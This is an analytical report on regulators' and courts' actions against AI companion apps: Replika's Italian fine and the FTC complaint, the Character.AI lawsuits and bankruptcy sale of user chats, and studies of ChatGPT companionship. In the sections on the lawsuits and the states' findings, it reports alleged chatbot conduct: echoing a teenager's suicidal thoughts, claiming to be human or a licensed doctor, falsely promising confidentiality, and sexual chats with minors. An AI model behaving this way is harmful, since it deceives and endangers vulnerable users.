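The Garante found that Luka had checked users' ages neither at registration nor later. Luka had added an age gate after the order, along with a 24-hour wait for anyone who failed it and software meant to recognise minors from what they wrote. The authority then tested these measures and found ways around all three:

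- A child could register with a false birth date, later change it to the real one in the profile, and keep using the app.
- Someone who failed the age gate could register at once by using a private browser window and a different email address.
- The software reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then merely asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

These tests show that Luka's measures were weak, but not how many minors used Replika, a number the Garante did not estimate. Under the GDPR, it was enough for a violation that Luka had not assessed the risk of children using the service or taken suitable steps to prevent it. The Garante also rejected the idea that a company could wait for a common European standard for age checks.

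The Garante had also accused Luka of breaking the rules on children's consent, but it dropped this charge because Replika was not offered to minors, so Luka did not need a legal basis for serving them. However, Luka's claim to exclude minors helped establish the infringement on age verification. A service only for adults had no need for children's data, so by collecting it Luka processed more than its stated purpose required.

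The reasoning is sensible in that it prevents a company from escaping responsibility for children by declaring that it has no child users. It is less convincing on the charge that the Garante dropped after accepting Luka's later description of the service. The terms of service that the Garante had quoted in 2023 allowed teenagers to use Replika with a parent's permission, and the 2025 decision does not explain how this fits with the finding that Luka never offered them the service.

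### The fine and the appeal

In a press release of 19 May 2025, the Garante announced a fine of 5 million euros for Luka and a new investigation into how the company trained its model. The authority also gave Luka 30 days to correct its privacy policy and age checks. The title of *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is misleading because the decision ordered these corrections and did not reinstate the 2023 ban.

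Luka appealed, and in May 2026 the Garante's website still listed the case as pending. A court could decide it on jurisdiction alone, without considering age checks or privacy policies. The Court of Rome annulled a Garante decision against OpenAI solely on that ground on 18 March 2026, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

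Luka had made its own objection to the Garante's jurisdiction in 2023. The authority in the EU country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border data-protection cases against it. Luka said that it had staff in the Netherlands who took part in decisions about Replika, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante replied that Luka had provided no address, company name or documents for a Dutch establishment, and that Luka's own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. Luka would presumably need better evidence to win on this point, so the OpenAI judgment is a poor guide to its chances.

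### The complaint to the FTC

In the United States, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC on 28 January 2025 to investigate Replika for deceptive and unfair practices. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) lists their main allegations about advertising. The groups accuse Luka of promising therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misrepresenting scientific research and inventing testimonials, some with real people's social-media handles attached. They also object to claims that Replika can teach languages and improve users' finances, and say that several advertisements targeted teenagers.

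If the allegations are accurate, Luka's advertisements promised much the same mental-health benefits that its executives had been wary of building the company around. The app's medical-advice disclaimer would not necessarily correct such a promise.

The allegations about testimonials and research would be the easiest to prove. An investigator could ask Luka who the satisfied customers were and compare the advertisements with the studies they cited, without needing any usage data. The groups also say Replika's design deceives people into unhealthy attachments by making the chatbot as humanlike as possible. This would be harder to prove, because someone can know that a chatbot is software and still grow attached to it. According to Chow, the groups also describe more specific sales tactics. They allege that the app sent blurred "romantic" pictures that led to an offer of the premium version,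 and urged people to upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. The allegation about blurred pictures matches what reviewers had reported on Google Play.

Replika did not respond to Time's requests for comment. In 2024, Kuyda had answered some earlier criticisms by telling the Washington Post that a company could not anticipate everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved greatly. That is a reasonable reply to complaints about an occasional bad answer from the chatbot, but it does not address the advertisements Luka wrote or when it chose to offer a subscription.

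The FTC has not announced any action on the complaint, though it later opened a study of companion chatbots from other companies. Chow reported at the time that the agency's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, might be unsympathetic. In a 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, Ferguson had argued against "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". That view would weaken a case based on emotional dependence, but not one based on invented testimonials.

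Luka now says that it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence, according to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026) ("My Girlfriend Is an AI and Has Left Me"). But it still sells romance. On 3 December 2026, the software directory entry *Replika AI Companion* listed prices taken from Luka's own "AI girlfriend" page, starting at $79.99 a year. The two positions are compatible, since romance need not be explicit. However, a customer who pays for a girlfriend may reasonably expect intimacy, so Luka should explain how much the chatbot will allow before the customer pays.

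## Character.AI, from entertainment app to bankruptcy sale

Luka sold Replika as a friend, a partner and a wellness aid. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, has mostly kept to one description, entertainment. Its "About" page invited people to "connect, learn, and tell stories". In October 2025 Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, spoke of building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes". The company went bankrupt a year later. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, described it to the court as an "entertainment platform" for experiences with "fictional or imagined characters" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The Trustee presumably took that wording from the company.

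Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, accusing them of marketing a dangerous product as harmless. But the state accepts in its *Complaint* (Kentucky Attorney General's Office, 2026) that Character.AI "was designed for interactive entertainment" and not for factual accuracy. That fits the finding by Kieserman and colleagues that many popular characters resemble those in romance novels.

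The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were less consistent. In a podcast in January 2023, four months after the launch, Shazeer predicted that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed" and said he wanted to "let people use it however they want". His remarks show that emotional support was a foreseeable use almost from the start, though one podcast is not an advertising campaign.

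The company relied heavily on disclaimers to separate fiction from reality. Each chat carried a notice that the character was not a real person and that users should treat its words as fiction. In December 2024 the company made this notice more prominent. It still allowed characters called "therapist", "psychologist" or "doctor", but added a stronger warning that users should not rely on them for professional advice. This approach makes sense for a story that includes a doctor, but it works less well if, as Kentucky alleges, the chatbots sometimes told users that they were real.

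### The families' lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death case against the company in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to her complaint, as Kentucky summarises it, Sewell paid for a subscription and had highly sexual conversations with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. He grew attached to one called "Dany" and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. The complaint alleges that when he began to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot echoed them.

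Some of these conversations read like fan fiction. The characters came from a television series, and in one exchange Sewell played his own character, "Jaeden Targaryen". But if the complaint quotes his journal accurately, he believed he was in love. He could have been acting out a story and forming an attachment at the same time.

Two other families sued in Texas in December 2024, and the reported harms included self-harm by minors. In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who had died by suicide, sued in Colorado. They say she bonded with "Hero", a character from a video game, and that other characters drew her into sexual conversations. The television programme *60 Minutes* later reported that she had mentioned 55 times that she intended to end her life, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. Two more suits that month, in Colorado and New York,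 concerned sexualised conversations with minors. By October 2026 at least seven families had sued, according to Smalley.

These are allegations, and some are much easier to prove than others. Chat logs can show what a chatbot and a child wrote to each other, but not what would have happened without the app, especially if the child may have turned to it because he or she was already unhappy.

### The Garcia ruling and the settlements

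On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the Florida court refused most of the company's request to dismiss Garcia's case. At this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would give her a remedy. The ruling therefore contains no finding about how Sewell died or what the company knew.

One dispute was about whether Character.AI is a product. American product liability law covers defective goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas, such as those in a book or film. Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as failing to confirm users' ages or giving them no way to exclude indecent content, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia can therefore pursue a product claim that the app should have checked Sewell's age, but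 not one that Dany's romantic ideas were harmful in themselves.

In practice, a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. For example, a tendency to express love for the user is part of the design, but the user encounters it only as words.

The other dispute was about free speech. The company compared talking to its chatbots with interacting with a video game character, which the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects. Calling the app entertainment had legal value here because the amendment strongly protects fiction, even when it is violent or disturbing. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model should qualify.

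The judge's ruling left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and she might have decided differently on a fuller record. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts, though other plaintiffs can cite it.

The case never reached a jury. Garcia had also sued Google because of its ties to Character.AI, and on 7 January 2026 court filings showed that both companies and Character.AI's founders had agreed to settle her case and four others from Texas, Colorado and New York. The parties did not announce the terms. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that Character.AI settled multiple suits. A settlement may reflect the strength of the claims, the cost of a trial or the prospect of bad publicity, so, like the ruling, it is not a finding against the company.

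### "Therapists", "physicians" and the states

Kentucky filed its complaint the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes it as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Texas had been investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies over minors' privacy and safety, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office. Several other states had opened investigations after Garcia sued.

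Kentucky mainly attacks Character.AI's claims about safety, including a 2024 statement that the product should "never produce responses that are likely to harm users", so its case does not depend on proving that the product is something other than entertainment. An investigator can test such a claim against the company's own chat records and complaints. The company could answer that "should never" expresses an aim, and that no reasonable parent would take it as a guarantee. Much of the state's evidence is still secret, because long passages that would contain user numbers and chat excerpts are blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

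Characters that present themselves as professionals are a more specific problem. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that, in tests by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups, a chatbot playing a therapist assured the tester that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. That accusation is easier to judge than most in this field, because the board can check what the chatbot said without knowing whether most of the character's users wanted advice or fiction.

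In October 2026 the states summarised their investigations in a notice to the bankruptcy court, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny. They had found "possible violations" involving chatbots posing as professionals, minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, weak age checks, misleading safety claims and state privacy laws. No court has ruled on these. The states had also tried and failed to agree terms with the company, and only Kentucky's attorney general had sued by then.

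### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chat time, initially to two hours a day.

Character.AI explained that news reports and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats, and about how open-ended AI chat might affect them even if the content filters worked perfectly. If the company had been worried only about sexual or violent scenes, it could have focused on improving the filters. By also removing the conversations, it acknowledged a concern about teenagers' relationship with the chatbot, which the description of the app as entertainment leaves out. It did not admit that the chats had harmed anyone. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*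 quotes the company's view that its measures were in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

Teenagers could still make videos, streams and stories with characters. In Stories, a user chooses characters and a scenario, and the app generates scenes between them. This brings the product closer to the company's description, because the teenager directs a story instead of confiding in a character. Kentucky objects that Stories still showed minors explicit relationships and violence. If that is true, the company did more to address teenagers' attachment to characters than to address the content they saw.

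The ban's effectiveness depended on how well the company could identify users under 18. Until late 2025 it had relied entirely on the birth date that users typed in. The company now said it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside services such as Persona, an identity-checking company. Adults whom the software misclassified as teenagers would have to prove their age or lose the chats, a real drawback for those who want to keep their role-play private.

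Evidence on whether the ban worked is thin and comes mostly from the company's critics. Researchers who appeared on *60 Minutes* in December 2025 had logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue a chat. They did this after the company announced its changes, but possibly before the ban took full effect. The states argued in October 2026 that the ban reached only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that children could get around it, and that the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time. This evidence shows that some children could get through, but not how many stopped chatting or how many moved to the small sites that recruited departing users.

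### Accounts, ages and risk scores

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential liabilities from lawsuits. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale of its assets. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on its blog, the company wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. Those assets included an unusually intimate record of how people use a companion product.

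The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They say the records cover more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The numbers come from the company's own records. Bot Mutiny gives a more exact figure of 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025. About one in ten had a declared age under 18.

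The number of accounts used by minors is probably higher. Before late 2025, nothing stopped a 12-year-old from entering an adult's birth date to get fewer restrictions. If 5% of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to minors, that would add almost a million. The figure also leaves out accounts created after March 2025. Someone who joined at 16 and has since turned 18 might be counted as an adult, although the account contains conversations they had as a child.

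The 2.1 million figure is best understood as a likely minimum for accounts that minors have used. It can't be converted directly into a number of children, because a teenager could open several accounts and many accounts may have been abandoned after a day.

Figures for time spent need even more care. The US Trustee told the court that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. If they all visited every day, that would be some 43 billion minutes a month. An August 2025 press report cited by Kentucky put the total at just over 2 billion minutes a month, or about three minutes a day for each of 20 million users. Occasional visitors could explain part of this twentyfold difference, but not all of it. The 120-minute average may cover only the most active users, or only the days on which people open the app, and a regulator worried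 about dependence would need to know which.

#### What the company could see

Kentucky alleges that the company tracked usage by age group, including children under 13, which, if true, could count as actual knowledge under American children's privacy law. In March 2025 the company began offering parents a summary of their teenager's average daily time, favourite characters and time spent with each one, so it could measure individual use in some detail. Kentucky criticises the summary for hiding the content of chats from parents, although showing it would have exposed a 17-year-old's private thoughts.

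The states have also disclosed that the company gave risk scores to users it had flagged. According to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026), the data for sale link these scores with chats, profiles and IP addresses. The chats cover subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some were with "therapist" and "physician" characters.

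The states' press releases do not explain what the scores measure. If they measure the risk of suicide or self-harm, the company had a list of people who were using its entertainment app while in serious distress, and it could hardly argue that such use was unforeseeable. But the scores could partly reflect spam or breaches of the rules. A score from 2023 would show that the company knew of the problem before the lawsuits, while one from 2026 might result from the extra monitoring it introduced that year. An automated score also does not prove that any employee looked at it.

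Treating the scores mainly as evidence against the company also risks giving companies another reason not to look for users in danger. The sale creates a different problem, because a score that the company calculated to protect a vulnerable person could help a later owner target the same person with advertising.

### Whether the company had promised not to sell

Character.AI's users had received several messages about what would happen to their conversations.

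| Where | What users or the court were told |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy, as the states quote it | The company does not sell personal information |
| "Business Transfers" clause, July 2026 | The company may disclose certain information in a sale of its assets |
| "Therapist" character, in consumer groups' tests | Whatever the user shares stays between the two of them |
| Sale contract, 16 November 2026 | Chats and account data go to the buyer without further consent |
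| Auction announcement, 2 December 2026 | Data go with the platform, except those of under-18 accounts |

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes the promise not to sell from the California release. On an ordinary reading, a company that makes this promise and then sells the chats to a stranger has broken it. The company answers that selling a business together with its customer records is different from selling the records. Similarly, California's privacy law does not count a transfer of personal data as a "sale" when a buyer takes over all or part of a business, including in bankruptcy, provided the buyer uses the data consistently with the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless calls the planned sale illegal under federal and state law. The company has a reasonable argument about the word "sell", but it would be stronger if the contract obliged the buyer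 to respect users' choices.

According to the news digest *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), bankruptcy law restricts a sale if the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy prohibited it from transferring personal data to unaffiliated parties. The sale must then either follow the policy or go through a review, for which the Trustee appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on what users would lose and how to reduce the harm.

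So the protection depends on what the company had promised, regardless of what users told its chatbots. If two apps held identical records of users' suicidal thoughts, the one with the vaguer privacy policy could sell its records more easily.

Character Technologies told the court on 27 October that its policy permitted the transfer, so it did not need an ombudsman. The Trustee disagreed the same day, calling the clause "ambiguous" because it mentions disclosing information but not transferring or selling it, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The company had also updated the policy on 1 July, when it was apparently already looking for a buyer. The timing looks suspicious, but the update may have changed little of importance, since the August 2025 version already had a business-transfer clause that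 let the company disclose certain information in a sale. The Trustee asked the company to produce the earlier versions so that the court could check.

The filing also quotes the chatbots' assurances of privacy, including one chatbot's promise to share nothing "without your explicit permission". The company can fairly say that a character's lines are not company policy, and that it warned users to treat them as fiction. That defence is weaker for assurances of privacy than for events in a story, because someone who asks a "therapist" whether a conversation is private is usually deciding what to reveal, and the company's own software gave the answer. Under the FTC's policy on deception, a clause in the privacy policy might not be enough to correct that answer.

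### The ombudsman and the states' conditions

The states backed the Trustee's request for an ombudsman. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require one but "strongly encouraged" the company to consider it, according to the digest. The company said it would consent to an appointment "under appropriate circumstances" but was too short of money for a much longer process. An ombudsman has to be in place at least seven days before the sale hearing, and the company did not mention one when it announced the auction result. The genetic-testing company 23andMe's bankruptcy case did have an ombudsman when it sold its assets in 2025.

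The states had set out their conditions for any buyer in mid-October, when the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) put the coalition at 40 attorneys general. They wanted the buyer to:

- check ages by some means beyond a self-declared birth date, and restrict minors' open-ended chats;
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, and maintain safeguards for users in crisis;
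- run a privacy programme, and offer an opt-out from advertising that works on all of a user's devices;
- train models on chats only as far as users and parents had validly agreed;
- let all users delete their data before the sale;
- stop making misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

Almost all of these would apply whether the new owner called the app entertainment, wellness or companionship. Because the sale already needed the court's approval, the states were asking the court to use it to regulate what people do on Character.AI and what the company knows about them.

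The template contract that the company filed on 5 November included none of the conditions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The signed version added statements in which the company vouched for its handling of consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after the sale. The contract also requires a court order that frees the buyer from liability for earlier "user interactions".

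Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer unless users agreed to a change, but the attorneys general say that under the proposed terms it would not. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell the data again. Ordinary privacy laws would still apply to the buyer in states that have them, but a condition in the sale order would be clearer and would protect users everywhere.

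### The buyers and the auction

Disney was the first bidder. In 2025 it had demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters and had complained that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. It offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The offer did not include the app or users' data.

For the rest, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal an investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Harrison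 Dupré reports. The states could not judge what a new owner was likely to do with the chats without knowing who it was, though an investor can have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

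The company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep Character.AI running and that users' information would go with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories. This argument is serious because the platform would probably close without a buyer. Replika users' reaction to losing a single feature suggests how some people would react to losing every character they had made.

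The argument doesn't justify transferring everything. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, but its records include 21.6 million accounts in the United States. If each active user has one account, more than 9 million of the US accounts are idle or deleted in a typical month, even if every active user is American. People with idle accounts gain little from uninterrupted access. The court could let active users' accounts move to the buyer after clear notice and a chance to delete them, and require people with idle accounts to opt in. Saubestre would require everyone to opt in.

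The company also said it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data to Smirks and Pangs. If the court makes that binding, it will meet one of the states' main demands and make many of November's headlines about the sale of children's chats out of date. But the announcement does not explain how the company will identify these users. If it relies on declared ages, it will hand over the chats of every child who claimed to be an adult. Its age-estimation software would identify some of those children, but would probably also exclude some adults by mistake. Adults' accounts may also contain chats from when they were minors, which the states want the court to protect too.

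Leaving children's accounts out of the sale would not remove what the AI models have already learned from them. Kentucky alleges that the company used children's data to improve its model without properly disclosing this, and the model is part of the sale. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. A pause would let the court find this out, but the company has little cash and might not survive the delay.

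Judge Shannon has not yet approved either sale. He postponed the hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company hopes to complete both sales around the end of the month. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, is entitled to buy the platform.

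## General assistants used for company and advice

Character.AI opens on a library of characters to talk to, while ChatGPT opens on an empty text box. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for writing, studying, coding and whatever else people need, and most people use it that way. But members of a large Reddit community for people with AI partners mention ChatGPT more often than any other chatbot.

### ChatGPT in a romance community

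Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI between December 2024 and August 2025, when the forum had more than 27,000 members. They used a language model to sort the posts, and by its count 36.7% mentioned ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 3.5% for Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Many posts named no chatbot, so ChatGPT made up a larger share of the 810 platform mentions, about two-thirds.

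These figures can't show which chatbot most people with an AI partner use. Replika's users have their own forum and less reason to post in a general one. The study counted posts, so one enthusiastic member could be counted many times, and Reddit supplied only the highest-ranked posts. OpenAI also replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, and many members wrote about losing their companion.

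The figures also don't show how many ChatGPT users have such a relationship. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cites a claim that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. Even if all 27,000 forum members used ChatGPT, they would be about three in every 100,000 users. Most people in love with a chatbot presumably never join such a forum, so the true number could be far higher.

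About one post in six in the study explained how the relationship began. In roughly 60% of those, it had developed unintentionally, most often out of work or another practical task. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which overstates the finding, since the other 40% had sought it out. Members may also prefer to say the relationship was unintentional, because that counters the stereotype that they were lonely or desperate.

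Many users work hard to turn a general assistant into a companion. They save descriptions of its "voice" in ChatGPT's settings, correct replies that sound too neutral, and share instructions for getting around limits on emotional attachment. OpenAI can fairly say that it did not sell these users a companion product. Users who start with a practical task, such as a spreadsheet, and gradually come to depend on the chatbot have done much less to bring about their dependence.

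### Moving between tasks and company

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) compared heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. It surveyed 101 users of each, all of whom had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 15 from each group.

The companies' descriptions closely matched people's main use. Fourteen of the 15 Replika users interviewed mainly wanted companionship, and 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks. In the survey, people ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first and "partner" last, with "therapist" a little above "friend". Replika users ranked "friend" first, but ranked "assistant" as highly as "partner".

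About half of the Replika users also had it help with practical tasks, such as writing or practising a language, and about a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it or used it as a counsellor. One father began by asking ChatGPT medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic illness, and later turned to it for emotional support. A young man who had moved to a new city used it to cope with isolation. Many others deliberately avoided getting emotionally close to it, partly because they feared becoming dependent.

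That third is only about five of the 15 people interviewed, and the researchers chose heavy users, some from online groups for fans of the two chatbots. The proportion may be much lower among people who use ChatGPT once a week. Still, the father's story shows why asking users their purpose at sign-up would miss some of this use. He would have truthfully answered "medical information", and that answer would have become incomplete even though he hadn't changed product or settings.

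OpenAI has known since at least August 2025 that some users become emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Manoli and colleagues recount that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, complaints led it to restore the model temporarily and to try to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Some of the customers who complained probably just preferred the old model's writing, but OpenAI would now struggle to argue that emotional attachment to ChatGPT is unforeseeable.

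### What the companies counted

OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of their own users in 2025. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used software to classify messages from about a million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* looked at about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need prompted them. This category included advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

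Both studies support the companies' claim that companionship is a small part of what their assistants do. But the way they drew their categories probably kept the shares down:

- OpenAI gave each message one topic. A request for help with a text to an ex-husband could count as writing, and a question about coping with stress could count as health advice.
- Anthropic left out requests for stories and fictional dialogue, so a user who conducted a romance as fiction might not appear.
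- Neither study covered teenagers. OpenAI excluded users who had said they were under 18, and Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude.

Other samples give much higher figures. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. That figure is a share of users, each of whom might send only a few social or emotional messages among hundreds about work. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. Those logs came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access through a research site, and they may have differed greatly from ordinary customers. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, much of what is known comes from short-term studies or the companies'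 own disclosures.

#### From a small share to millions of people

The share of messages about a topic doesn't directly show how many people discuss it. In mid-2025 about 700 million people sent ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week, and the 1.9% about relationships came to 342 million. If everyone who discussed relationships sent ten such messages a week, that would be 34 million people, or about 5% of users. At a hundred messages each, it would be 3.4 million people, or 0.5%.

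In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs appeared in 0.03% of messages, a share one-fifth as large. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the two user shares have not changed, each now amounts to about 1.5 million people a week.

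OpenAI's attachment category covered only people who seemed to rely on the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. If 1% or 2% of ChatGPT's users also came to it for ordinary company, that would be 10 or 20 million people. Character.AI had about 12 million total monthly users when it went bankrupt, so ChatGPT could have more companion users than Character.AI had, even if 98% of ChatGPT's users never wanted a companion.

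### Advice about mental health

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2026. The research institute RAND reports a matching figure in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of those who had done so had not told anyone about it.

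The question was broad enough to include both a student nervous about an exam and one with severe depression. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) notes that the survey of 1,009 people did not distinguish therapy chatbots from general ones. The survey therefore can't show how many respondents used ChatGPT or how many had an illness that needed treatment.

#### Why the device rules rarely apply

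Whether medical-device law covers a product depends on its intended use, and products marketed for stress or relaxation usually count as unregulated "wellness" products. Companies make even fewer such claims about general assistants.

*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, but no generative AI product for a mental-health condition. Moen writes for a company that sells a mental-health app, though anyone can check the claim against the FDA's public list. The agency has authorised narrower software, such as Motivista, a non-conversational prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

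An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care, and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). A discussion paper creates no new duties, so the ordinary test of intended use still applies.

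Under this test, a small company that runs a clinical trial and then advertises a chatbot for depression needs the FDA's permission. OpenAI doesn't, although far more depressed people probably talk to ChatGPT. The distinction is defensible because a patient who buys a treatment relies on the claim that it works, and the FDA can't examine every product that people turn to when they are unhappy. But it means the device rules protect people according to what a company promised them, and no company promised treatment to most of the young people who ask chatbots for advice.

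OpenAI's published figures on suicidal users show that it knows about this use, and knowledge can be evidence of intent. But using the figures as evidence of intent would give companies a reason not to look for people in crisis, as would using Character.AI's risk scores that way.

Other laws may apply to the advice itself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). If a court accepts that argument, what ChatGPT told him will matter more than how OpenAI described the product.

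### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it switches on for users it knows or suspects are aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders.

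The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families. It was already testing ChatGPT in July, so it could run the same prompts before and after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. The testers posed as teenagers. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service.

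| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed about a quarter of the cases both before and after. The three-point fall is about six prompts and could be chance. The larger fall in how often it gave hotlines may have come from a change in the underlying model, as the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges. The institute's clinical reviewers thought that much of the advice was sound, and ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It gave some resource on 88% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but the institute's threshold was 95%, and missing it was enough for an "unacceptable" safety rating.

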